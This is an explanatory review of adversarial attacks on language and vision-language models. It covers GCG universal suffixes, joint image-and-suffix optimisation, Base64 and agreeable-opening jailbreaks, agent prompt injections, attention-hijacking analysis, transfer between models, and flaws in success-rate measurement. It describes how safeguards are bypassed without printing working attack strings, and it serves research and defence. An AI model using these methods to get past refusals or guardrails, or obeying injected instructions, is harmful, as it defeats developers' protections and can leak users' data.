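# Adaptive attacks on language and multimodal models: universal perturbations, encoded instructions, and text in images and spatial layouts

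## What is an adversarial attack on a generative model, and when is it adaptive?

An adversarial attack on a generative model changes the model's input with the aim of causing behavior its developer tried to prevent. Generative models produce open-ended content such as text or images. Large language models read and write text, and multimodal models also accept images, audio or video. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and many add separate software that screens inputs and outputs.

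An adversarial perturbation is the change an attacker makes to the input. Some attackers run a program that searches for an effective string of characters or pattern of pixels. Others rewrite the request in a cipher encoding, a reversible substitution that the model can decode. An attacker can also write the request as readable text inside an image (a typographic attack), or arrange its characters on a two-dimensional page so that the meaning depends on their positions (a spatial layout attack).

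*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives a common notation in which the model is a function F, the original input is X and the perturbation is δ. A jailbreaker looks for the δ that makes harmful content in the output F(X + δ) most likely, usually under a limit on the size of δ. That limit comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker might be allowed to alter each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. But *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers studying language models almost always let the attacker type anything, because any input could in principle draw out a harmful answer.

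### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and access

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce output it is supposed to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider diverts the model from its user's task by hiding an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whose intent the attacker works against, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that could harm the public, while an injection can leak one user's private data, delete files or send emails in that user's name.

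Attackers also differ in what they can see. With white-box access, they have the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. With black-box access, they see only the system's responses. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access into interfaces that return a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and those that return only the finished text. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access and 16 assumed white-box access; the rest assumed partial knowledge or covered several levels of access. An attacker who lacks the target's weights can still build an attack on another model and rely on transfer, meaning that the attack also works on a model it was not made for.

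### What an attack success rate measures

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful under the study's own scoring rule. The judge that applies this rule to each response can be a person, a program that searches for stock phrases, or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a response and the original request and returns 1 or 0.

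The success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If a request succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, that is about 0.98. The number 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported an 89% success rate for their own jailbreak method on a Llama 2 chat model and 31% for a rival method. Their method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the rival method drew only one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two percentages measure different things and cannot be used to rank the methods.

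Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model. They sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output very random, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each. The 83% is partly because a number of the requests are hardly harmful. They judged that only one of ten requests that the earlier study listed as forbidden political activity clearly broke the developer's policy.

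Errors by the judge distort the rate as well. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally safe systems, each with α = 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured values are 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These values would result if the judge had a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. They differ despite equal accuracy because the judge's errors are mostly false negatives on the first system and mostly false positives on the second.

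*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on the output of attacked models and found that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance. The human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This excluded the many plain refusals that any judge gets right, so accuracy over all responses would be higher. The finding matters most for attacks that make thousands of attempts per request, since every extra response is another chance for a false positive. A judge's mistakes can also make a defence look safer than it is. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defence blocks whatever the judge would mark as unsafe and so scores as perfectly safe.

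Human judges also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sorted responses by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, in which the model had misunderstood the request or strayed from it. They did not grade whether on-topic answers were correct, and this kind of scoring cannot detect a jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses on a task when it is prompted through a jailbreak.

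### Two boundaries to cross

A guardrail is a separate classifier or model that checks inputs, outputs or both and can block them. Its decision boundary separates the inputs it accepts from those it flags. In the following toy example, two numbers stand in for a whole request.

Suppose a filter represents each request as a point x, computes the score w·x + b with w = (3, 4), and flags the request when the score is at least 0. The length of w is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a request's distance from the boundary is its score divided by 5. Three requests that score 5, 10 and 15 lie 1, 2 and 3 units inside the flagged region. Now add the same shift, δ = (−1.92, −2.56), to all three. Each score changes by

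w·δ = 3 × (−1.92) + 4 × (−2.56) = −16.

The new scores are −11, −6 and −1, and the filter lets all three requests through. The shift is 3.2 units long and points directly opposite to w, because that direction lowers the score most for a given length. Any shift of more than 3 units in that direction would have gotten all three requests through.

This δ is a universal perturbation, meaning that it works on many different inputs, including ones the attacker did not use to find it. It is universal because w·δ does not depend on x, so a fourth request with a score of 12 would also get through. Real neural networks are not linear in this simple way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they behave largely linearly and that this is why adversarial perturbations exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recount this argument in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

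A second filter has weights (4, −3). The shift changes its scores by 4 × (−1.92) − 3 × (−2.56) = −7.68 + 7.68 = 0. The two filters' weight vectors are perpendicular, so the perturbation that gets every input past the first filter doesn't change the second filter's scores.

An attack on a chatbot with a guardrail has to cross two boundaries with the same input. One is the boundary the model learned in training between requests it answers and requests it refuses, and the other is the guardrail's. An attack can cross one and fail at the other. A perturbation might lower the filter's score while the model still recognises the request and refuses it, or it might garble the request so badly that the model cannot act on it. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter less capable than the model it protects may be unable to decode a request that the model decodes easily, which leaves the model's own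 refusal as the only barrier.

How much the second boundary adds depends on whether both boundaries fail on the same inputs. Suppose a guardrail misses 10% of attacks and the model, without the guardrail, would answer 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks succeed, but if both fail on the same inputs, 10% succeed, which is no better than using either boundary alone.

Image researchers faced the two-boundary problem earlier, when developers began to place a detector beside the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors. One, a separate network, caught 98% of the altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and detector into a single function, with "adversarial" as one extra class to avoid, and ran their usual attack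 on it. The attack succeeded every time and needed only about 10% more distortion than before. They had full access to both the classifier and the detector, whereas most people who attack a commercial chatbot have less access.

### Why trained refusals fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why a model's own refusals fail. The first, which they call competing objectives, is that a prompt can make the goals of the model's training conflict. Developers train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining), to follow instructions, and to refuse unsafe requests. In one family of attacks, the user tells the model to begin its answer with cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written that opening, a refusal is very unlikely to come next, judging by the pretraining text,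 so the model goes on to answer.

Wei and colleagues checked this by replacing the agreeable opening with a plain greeting. On GPT-4, success over 32 harmful requests fell from 22% to 6%, or roughly from seven requests to two. A second attack, which forbade the usual phrases of refusal, succeeded on 25% of the requests, but on none when the researchers inverted its rules. These counts are small, and the greeting comparison is uninformative for Anthropic's Claude v1.3 because the agreeable opening never worked on that model.

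The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more material than safety training, so a model gains abilities that its safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, which models learn from the web. Safety training probably contains few requests in that form. The attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of requests to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weaker model could not follow encoded instructions, so 91% of its responses were unclear.

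Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not fix either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers optimise for, and a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

The two causes are still largely hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the weights or training data of GPT-4 or Claude, and they described their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims empirical support for mismatched generalisation from compound attacks, which combine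 techniques that a model resists one at a time. But compound attacks make it hard to tell the two causes apart, since the strongest combinations in *Jailbroken* joined Base64 with the agreeable opening and the ban on refusal phrases, and so drew on both.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

The simplest way to test a defence is to run a static test set against it, which is a fixed collection of known attacks. An attack is adaptive when the attacker designs or tunes it against the particular defence being tested. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker builds it after the defence is complete, uses full knowledge of how the defence works, and is limited only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. If the developer changes the defence afterwards, the attacker is allowed to adapt again.

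Athalye and colleagues also recommend scoring a defence against the best attack for each input rather than the best attack on average. These scores differed when Wei and colleagues tested Claude v1.3. The best single attack succeeded on 84% of the 32 requests, but at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on every request. All the role-play attacks failed on that model, apparently because Anthropic had trained against them. Wei and colleagues call choosing among the 28 attacks for each request an adaptive attack, but it is a weak form of one because the attacker picks from a ready-made list instead of building a new attack for the defence.

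The distinction between static and adaptive tests comes from work on image classifiers in the 2010s. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that a training method called defensive distillation cut attack success on one network from 95.89% to 0.45%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner found that the method only enlarged the numbers entering the network's final step, which made the standard attack fail. After they scaled the numbers back down and made two other minor changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images. Two years later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine new defences and found that seven worked by making gradients useless to the attacker. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

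Adaptive testing then became normal practice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they chose to examine. Many developers had taken an attack that was adaptive against an older defence and run it on their own without redesigning it, so their test was static.

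Research on language models largely went back to testing defences against fixed collections of known prompts. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks and fully or substantially broke all of them. They consider adaptive testing to be in a worse state than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

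## How can one optimised string or image work on many requests?

The linear filter in the earlier toy example had one direction that lowered every request's score, and an attacker could compute it from the filter's two weights. A language model has billions of weights and is far from linear, so an attacker has to search for a universal perturbation. The attacker gathers a set of requests that the model refuses, defines a number that falls as the model comes closer to complying with all of them, and repeatedly changes the perturbation to lower it. The resulting perturbation often works on requests outside the set too.

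### The universal objective

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, gave this number its standard form for text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let x₁, …, xₘ be the requests. For each request xⱼ, let yⱼ be a compliant opening, meaning a short phrase that agrees to help and names the subject of the request. The attacker looks for the single perturbation δ that minimises

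L(δ) = −log p(y₁ | x₁ ⊕ δ) − … − log p(yₘ | xₘ ⊕ δ).

The expression xⱼ ⊕ δ means request j with δ attached, either as a suffix or as an image beside it. The term p(yⱼ | xⱼ ⊕ δ) is the probability that the model begins its answer to that request with exactly the opening yⱼ. It is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given the tokens before it. The negative logarithm is 0 when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The objective is universal because every term uses the same δ, even though the requests and openings differ.

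Suppose a model refuses to give recipes, and an attacker wants one suffix that works for bread, cake and pancakes. Suffix A gives the three compliant openings probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.01. Suffix B gives each of them 0.30, which is what a four-token opening has when each token has a probability of about 0.74. Using natural logarithms, the losses are

A: 0.11 + 4.61 + 4.61 = 9.32 (to two decimals)

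B: 1.20 + 1.20 + 1.20 = 3.61 (to two decimals).

The two suffixes have about the same average probability, with A's slightly higher. B still has a much lower loss, because the logarithm heavily penalises any request on which a suffix almost never works. The objective therefore favours a suffix that works moderately well on every request over one that works very well on a single request.

Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of the answer, for two reasons. A request usually has many acceptable answers, and the one an attacker writes down may not be the one the model would most naturally give. A full answer is also specific to one request, while an opening that agrees to help can be nearly the same for all of them. The method relies on the model to keep complying once it has started, a failure that Wei and colleagues attributed to competing objectives.

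The opening of the target response also has to name the subject of the request. Zou and colleagues point out that if the attacker aimed only for an agreeable first word, the search could settle on a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke. The loss would be low because the model would agree, but it would not answer the original request.

### Why text is harder to optimise than pixels

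The gradient, or slope of the loss, predicts the effect of a change well only if the change is small. An attacker can make changes to pixel values as small as they like. In projected gradient descent, the usual method for images, the attacker moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, brings any out-of-range value back into the permitted range, computes a new gradient and repeats.

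Many tiny changes add up. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values. Put each value on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the slope of the loss is 0.001 for every one of them. Moving each value by 1/255 in the favourable direction lowers the loss by about

150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 = 0.59,

although no single pixel has changed visibly.

An attacker can't change a token slightly, because each token is one entry in a fixed vocabulary and can only be kept or replaced with another entry. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, so a gradient exists, but following it a short way leads to a list that matches no token and that the attacker can't type. There are also too many suffixes to try them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even changing just one token of an existing suffix gives about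 640,000 options, too many to test at every step.

The gradient is still useful for making a shortlist of token swaps. It gives a linear estimate of how the loss would change if one token replaced another, but a swap is a large jump, so the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, a swap predicted to lower the loss by 0.9 might raise it by 0.3, while one predicted to lower it by 0.4 might lower it by 0.5. The attacker has to run the model on each candidate to find its real effect.

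Some researchers tried to avoid the problem by letting the tokens vary continuously during the search and converting the result to real tokens at the end. Zou and colleagues tested one such method, GBDA, on two open models. Its universal suffix succeeded on 6% of unseen requests to Vicuna-7B and none of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues instead proposed Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which combines the shortlist with testing. At each step, the program uses the gradient to list promising swaps at every position in the suffix. It then runs the model on a random sample of these swaps to measure the actual loss for each, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. The method is "greedy" because it takes the best swap it has tested without looking further ahead, and a "coordinate" is one position in the suffix. In the universal version, the program sums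 the gradients and the losses over all the requests in use.

Nasr and colleagues put the testing for a suffix of only 20 tokens at 256,000 evaluations, from 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each step. A universal search needs more because the program has to test each candidate on every request in use. With 25 requests, it could need up to 6.4 million evaluations, though the real figure is lower because GCG starts with one request and adds the others as it succeeds.

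Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix over 25 harmful requests and then tested it on 100 new ones. On Vicuna-7B, the suffix succeeded on all 25 original requests and 98% of the new ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 88% and 84%. These small drops are the main evidence that the suffix affected refusal in general and was not just fitted to the original 25 requests. However, all the requests came from a benchmark that Zou and colleagues wrote themselves, which consists of short instructions on a limited range of themes, so the new requests were similar to the original ones.

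Details of the search made a large difference. Like GCG, the earlier method AutoPrompt uses gradients to shortlist swaps and then tests the candidates, but at each step it considers swaps at only one position, chosen in advance. It matched GCG on Vicuna-7B, but on Llama-2-7B-Chat its universal suffix worked on only 35% of unseen requests. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the search was poor, and a better search may find a suffix that works.

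The universal suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat also succeeded more often than suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised separately for individual requests, which worked 56% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the universal search used more computation, but it shows that requiring a suffix to work on many requests need not weaken it.

### Optimising an image and a suffix together

An attacker can target a multimodal model through pixels and tokens at once. In *Align is not Enough*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched for one image and one suffix that a user could attach together to any request. Their program alternates between adjusting the image in small pixel steps with the suffix fixed and improving the suffix by testing token swaps with the image fixed. Both steps optimise the same universal objective, again over 25 requests, so the image and suffix are fitted to each other.

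Each test used 100 unseen requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. On the open model LLaVA-7B, the pair succeeded on 80% of requests, compared with 75% for a GCG suffix alone and 46% for an image alone. On a second open model, MiniGPT-v2-7B, the pair reached 85%, the suffix 77% and the image 66%. The pair's five-point lead over the suffix on LLaVA-7B could be due to chance. Its clearer advantage is that it needed a suffix of only 10 tokens, while the GCG suffix had 20. Wang and colleagues argue that a shorter run of meaningless text is less likely to trigger a filter that looks for improbable wording.

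The image alone did worst, even though pixels are easier to optimise. On LLaVA-7B, it met no refusals on the 25 requests it was optimised on, but it avoided refusal on only 56% of unseen requests. The suffix fell only from 96% to 92%. An image has thousands of adjustable values, which probably makes it easier to fit a particular set of requests without finding anything general. This does not always happen, since the image on MiniGPT-v2-7B fell only from 92% to 90%. Wang and colleagues suggest another reason for the suffix's strength, which is that it acts directly on the language model these systems use to interpret all their input.

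Wang and colleagues changed the pixels in small steps of 1/255 but set no limit on the total change, so the finished image may look nothing like the original. This matters little in a jailbreak, because the user uploads the image and doesn't need to disguise it.

### Why some suffixes are more universal than others

The objective explains how an attacker selects a universal suffix, but not what the suffix does inside the model. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, investigated this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes, each optimised for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests, giving almost 900,000 prompts. They defined a suffix's universality as its success rate across all the requests.

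Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A suffix optimised for just one request can therefore work on many others. How many varies by suffix, and *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) builds on this by treating universality as a measurable property of each suffix.

Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the effect to a few fixed formatting tokens that chat software inserts between the user's message and the model's answer to mark where one ends and the other begins. The model builds its representation of these tokens through attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens, nearly all of about 1,000 previously successful attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped attacks only occasionally.

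The suffix does more than produce an agreeable first word. When the researchers wrote the agreeable opening for the model in advance, blocking the same route still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. They also ran the test in reverse on 300 pairs of prompts, where each pair had the same request with a suffix that failed and with one that succeeded. Copying the attention output at the formatting tokens from the successful run into the failed run usually made the failed attack succeed.

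To measure how strongly a suffix controls these tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. At a given layer of the model, the attention output at the last formatting token is a vector y, the sum of contributions from all the earlier tokens. If y_T is the part contributed by some stretch of text T, the dominance of T is

D(T) = (y_T · y) / (y · y).

The dominance scores of all the parts add up to 1. Suppose only the suffix and the request contribute, with vectors (3, 3) and (1, −1). Then y = (4, 2) and y · y = 20. The suffix has a dominance score of (12 + 6)/20 = 0.9, and the request has a score of (4 − 2)/20 = 0.1. The model would begin its answer from a state that reflects the suffix far more than the request.

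GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times those of the other kinds of suffix tested, including hand-written jailbreaks. The harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking and define a suffix's hijacking strength as its average dominance over a set of requests.

Suffixes with stronger hijacking tend to be more universal. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between hijacking strength and universality was 0.55 at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), but the first and last layers showed no such relationship. The layer 20 correlation is moderate. By the usual measure, it accounts for about 30% of the variation in rank, so much of what makes a suffix universal remains unexplained. The relationship persisted when the researchers looked only at prompts that the model had refused, which means that strong hijacking is not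 simply a by-product of a successful answer.

A correlation can't show that hijacking causes universality, but Ben-Tov and colleagues also intervened on hijacking in both directions. When they rewarded strong attention to the suffix during the search, the average universality of the resulting suffixes rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, it rose only from 35% to 39%.

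In the other direction, they weakened hijacking while the model was running. They picked out the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the formatting tokens and reduced each to a tenth of its size. This requires neither retraining nor knowing which part of the text is the suffix. They tested it on 1,500 GCG prompts, about 60% of which had succeeded on each model before the change. They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, which scores open-ended answers, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

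| Model | Attack success, before and after | AlpacaEval, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

Usefulness fell by between 0.6 and 2.2 percentage points, a small loss for removing more than half of the successful attacks. The protection was weakest on the largest of the three models, where almost a quarter of the prompts still worked. The test was also static in the sense used earlier, because the researchers made the suffixes before they added the suppression. An attacker who knew about the suppression could search for suffixes that work through many weaker contributions instead of a few strong ones, but the test didn't measure how well that would work.

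### Results on newer models

The best-known GCG results come from models from 2023, and the original method does much worse on some newer ones. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three open models, with GPT-4o as the judge. It succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% of those to Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% of those to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. On requests for harmful code, its success rate on GPT-OSS-20B was higher, at 12.3%.

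Tan and colleagues at Hydrox AI attribute the decline to model size, but their three models also come from different developers with different safety training, so size is only one possible cause. They ran only 200 steps with 100 candidates each, or 20,000 evaluations, less than a tenth of the original budget. A search this small could easily miss effective suffixes on a large model. Their scoring comparison also suggests that older figures may be too high. The success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 62.6% to 93.3% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

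Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied prompt injection against agents, which are models that use tools such as email and calendars. This avoided the judging problem because they could check directly whether the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction. A universal attack in this setting has to work across different user tasks and attacker goals. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, GCG's universal injections succeeded in 24% of attempts, and injections made for one task at a time in 23%. One universal run took about 22 hours on a high-end graphics processor, compared with an hour and a half for a single task.

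Hofer and colleagues also replaced the gradient's shortlist with random swaps and left the rest of the method unchanged. On the two groups of tasks they tested, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The gradient seems to have contributed little there, and most of the success came from the repeated testing. This fits Nasr and colleagues' judgment that gradient-based attacks on text are "still unreliable". They generally recommend methods that work on the text itself.

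Universal injections can also be readable text. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write and revise such injections using only the target's responses, and the universal ones succeeded in 45% of attempts on Qwen3-4B after about 2.4 hours of search. The same method succeeded in just under 5% of attempts against GPT-5. Those successes were spread widely, with at least one of four independent attack attempts succeeding on 30% of the task combinations. The universal injections against GPT-5 never worked on travel booking, a type of task they had kept out of the search.

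Newer models can still have universal or near-universal weaknesses that a search can find, even though GCG has low success rates against them. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI coding agents devised new search algorithms, produced much stronger results with full access to the weights. It reports 100% success on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that serves as a guardrail, the new algorithms got up to 80% of harmful requests classified as safe, compared with 48% for the best earlier one. The attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B only had to make the model print one fixed word, which is easier than making an agent complete a task.

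All these targets date from 2025 or earlier, and the highest success rates require access to the weights, which attackers do not have for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Hofer and colleagues tested those two models with GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B, fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded.

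## When does an attack optimised on one model work on another?

If attacks made on open models regularly transfer to closed commercial ones, attackers can use any open model to develop attacks on closed models, and keeping weights secret protects a developer much less than it seems to.

Zou and colleagues claimed in 2023 that text suffixes transfer from open models to closed ones. They optimised suffixes on small open models, mainly two sizes of Vicuna, and tried them on commercial chatbots. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggested that the suffixes worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Meade, Patel and Reddy disputed the general claim a year later in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. The near-total failure of Qwen3-4B injections on GPT-5 and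 Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, also counts against it.

### What predicts whether a suffix transfers

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for measurable properties that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that do not. They used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models, with 100 random starts for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 results per model. Most of the study is therefore about transfer between requests on the same model, and only one part, with two of the models, is about transfer between models.

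The main properties depend on what researchers call the refusal direction. A model represents a request internally as a long list of numbers, its activations. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction v. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found that adding v makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. If a is the list of activations for a request alone and a′ is the list with a suffix attached, the suffix's push is

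push = a · v − a′ · v.

Suppose the refusal direction is v = (1, 0), and a suffix moves the activations from (5, 2) to (1, 5). The request alone has a refusal score of 5, the push away from refusal is 5 − 1 = 4, and the shift at right angles to the refusal direction is 5 − 2 = 3. Ball and colleagues used these three quantities in one regression to predict whether each attack would succeed.

Of the three quantities, only push predicted success on all four models. The success rates below follow from the published coefficients. They assume a typical request and suffix, with the other two quantities at their averages.

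| Model | Success at average push | Success at one standard deviation more push | Variation the regression accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2.9% | 39% | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.7% | 19% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.06% | 2.1% | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.14% | 0.4% | 19% |

The other properties had less consistent effects. Requests with a high refusal score were harder to jailbreak on three of the models, but when Ball and colleagues tested this property alone, it mattered only on Vicuna. The shift at right angles helped on two models and hurt on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one accounted for less than 5% of the variation on every model.

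The test of transfer between models used only two small models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which resists attacks better, worked on Qwen more often than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Push again predicted success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but in the other direction too few attacks succeeded to show any pattern. The evidence that push explains transfer between models therefore comes from one direction between one pair of models. Measuring push also requires a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

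Ball and colleagues then changed the search to reward push. On Llama 3.2, the share of successful attacks rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell to about 1% when the reward was too strong. Push probably has some causal effect, but much less than the regression might suggest.

### Images that failed to transfer

Images looked more promising, since an attacker can adjust pixels much more finely than words. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Most open VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, a connector converts those numbers into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer.

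*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this route. The researchers used more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built themselves so that they could vary one part at a time. They optimised universal images against 30 of these models, one model at a time, and tried each image on the others. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful the answers were, and the researchers compared each image's score with its score before optimisation.

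Every image that Schaeffer and colleagues optimised jailbroke the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had gone through safety training. Almost none worked on other models, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, and the choice of starting image made no difference. They also optimised images against eight models at once, a standard way to improve transfer between image classifiers. These images worked on all eight, even for requests not used in the optimisation, but failed on every other model tested.

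They found transfer only between models that were nearly copies of each other. Four of their VLMs had the same parts and starting weights, and differed only in that three had additional training data. An image made for the first raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. Transfer also weakened as a single model was trained further. An image made after one pass through the training data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, where the score without an attack was about 30%.

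One near-copy had an extra early training stage that adjusted only the connector, and no image transferred to it, even from an ensemble of eight close relatives. For the other near-copies, attacking eight relatives together brought the score close to its maximum. An attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed commercial model, but may well have them for a product that a company built by lightly retraining an open model.

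Schaeffer and colleagues were careful to say that they had not shown such attacks to be impossible. They had tried hard and mostly failed.

### Shared inputs and private representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that whether an attack transfers depends on where the attacker makes the change, which would explain why text attacks transfer when image attacks do not. All models receive the same input, and models trained on similar data learn to respond to it in similar ways, so a change to the input should affect them alike. But each model's representation, the internal numbers it computes from the input, can differ completely from another's, so there is no reason to expect a change made there to carry over.

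The two filters in the earlier toy example illustrate this. Suppose the first filter represents a request as the numbers (a, b) and gives it the score 3a + 4b. The second represents the same request as (b, −a) and uses the weights (4, −3), so its score is 4b + 3a. The two scores are equal for every request. For example, if a = 1 and b = 2, both are 11. An attacker who rewords the request therefore changes both scores by the same amount. But adding (−1.92, −2.56) to each filter's internal numbers lowers the first filter's score by 16 and does not change the second's.

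Gupta and colleagues proved a general version, in which each representation has H numbers and the second model's representation is a random rotation of the first's. The best attack of a given size on the first model keeps a fraction R of its effect on the second, where R is the cosine of a random angle. R is distributed symmetrically around 0, so half the time the attack pushes the second model's score the wrong way. The typical size of R is about √(2/(πH)), or 0.012 when H is 4,096. At that H, the chance that the attack keeps at least a tenth of its effect is below three in a billion.

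The proof is sound, but it assumes two models with identical outputs whose representations differ only by a rotation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ in other ways, and they tested the idea on three kinds of model.

The first experiments used ten image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Universal changes to the pixels worked almost as well on new classifiers as on the attacked ones. Changes to the internal layers worked on the attacked classifiers but rarely on others. The occasional successes were at the first layer, where the representations have had little chance to diverge.

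An experiment on language models compared ordinary suffixes with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words. Soft prompts hardly ever transferred between independently developed models, but they did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in some additional training. The representations of any two of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

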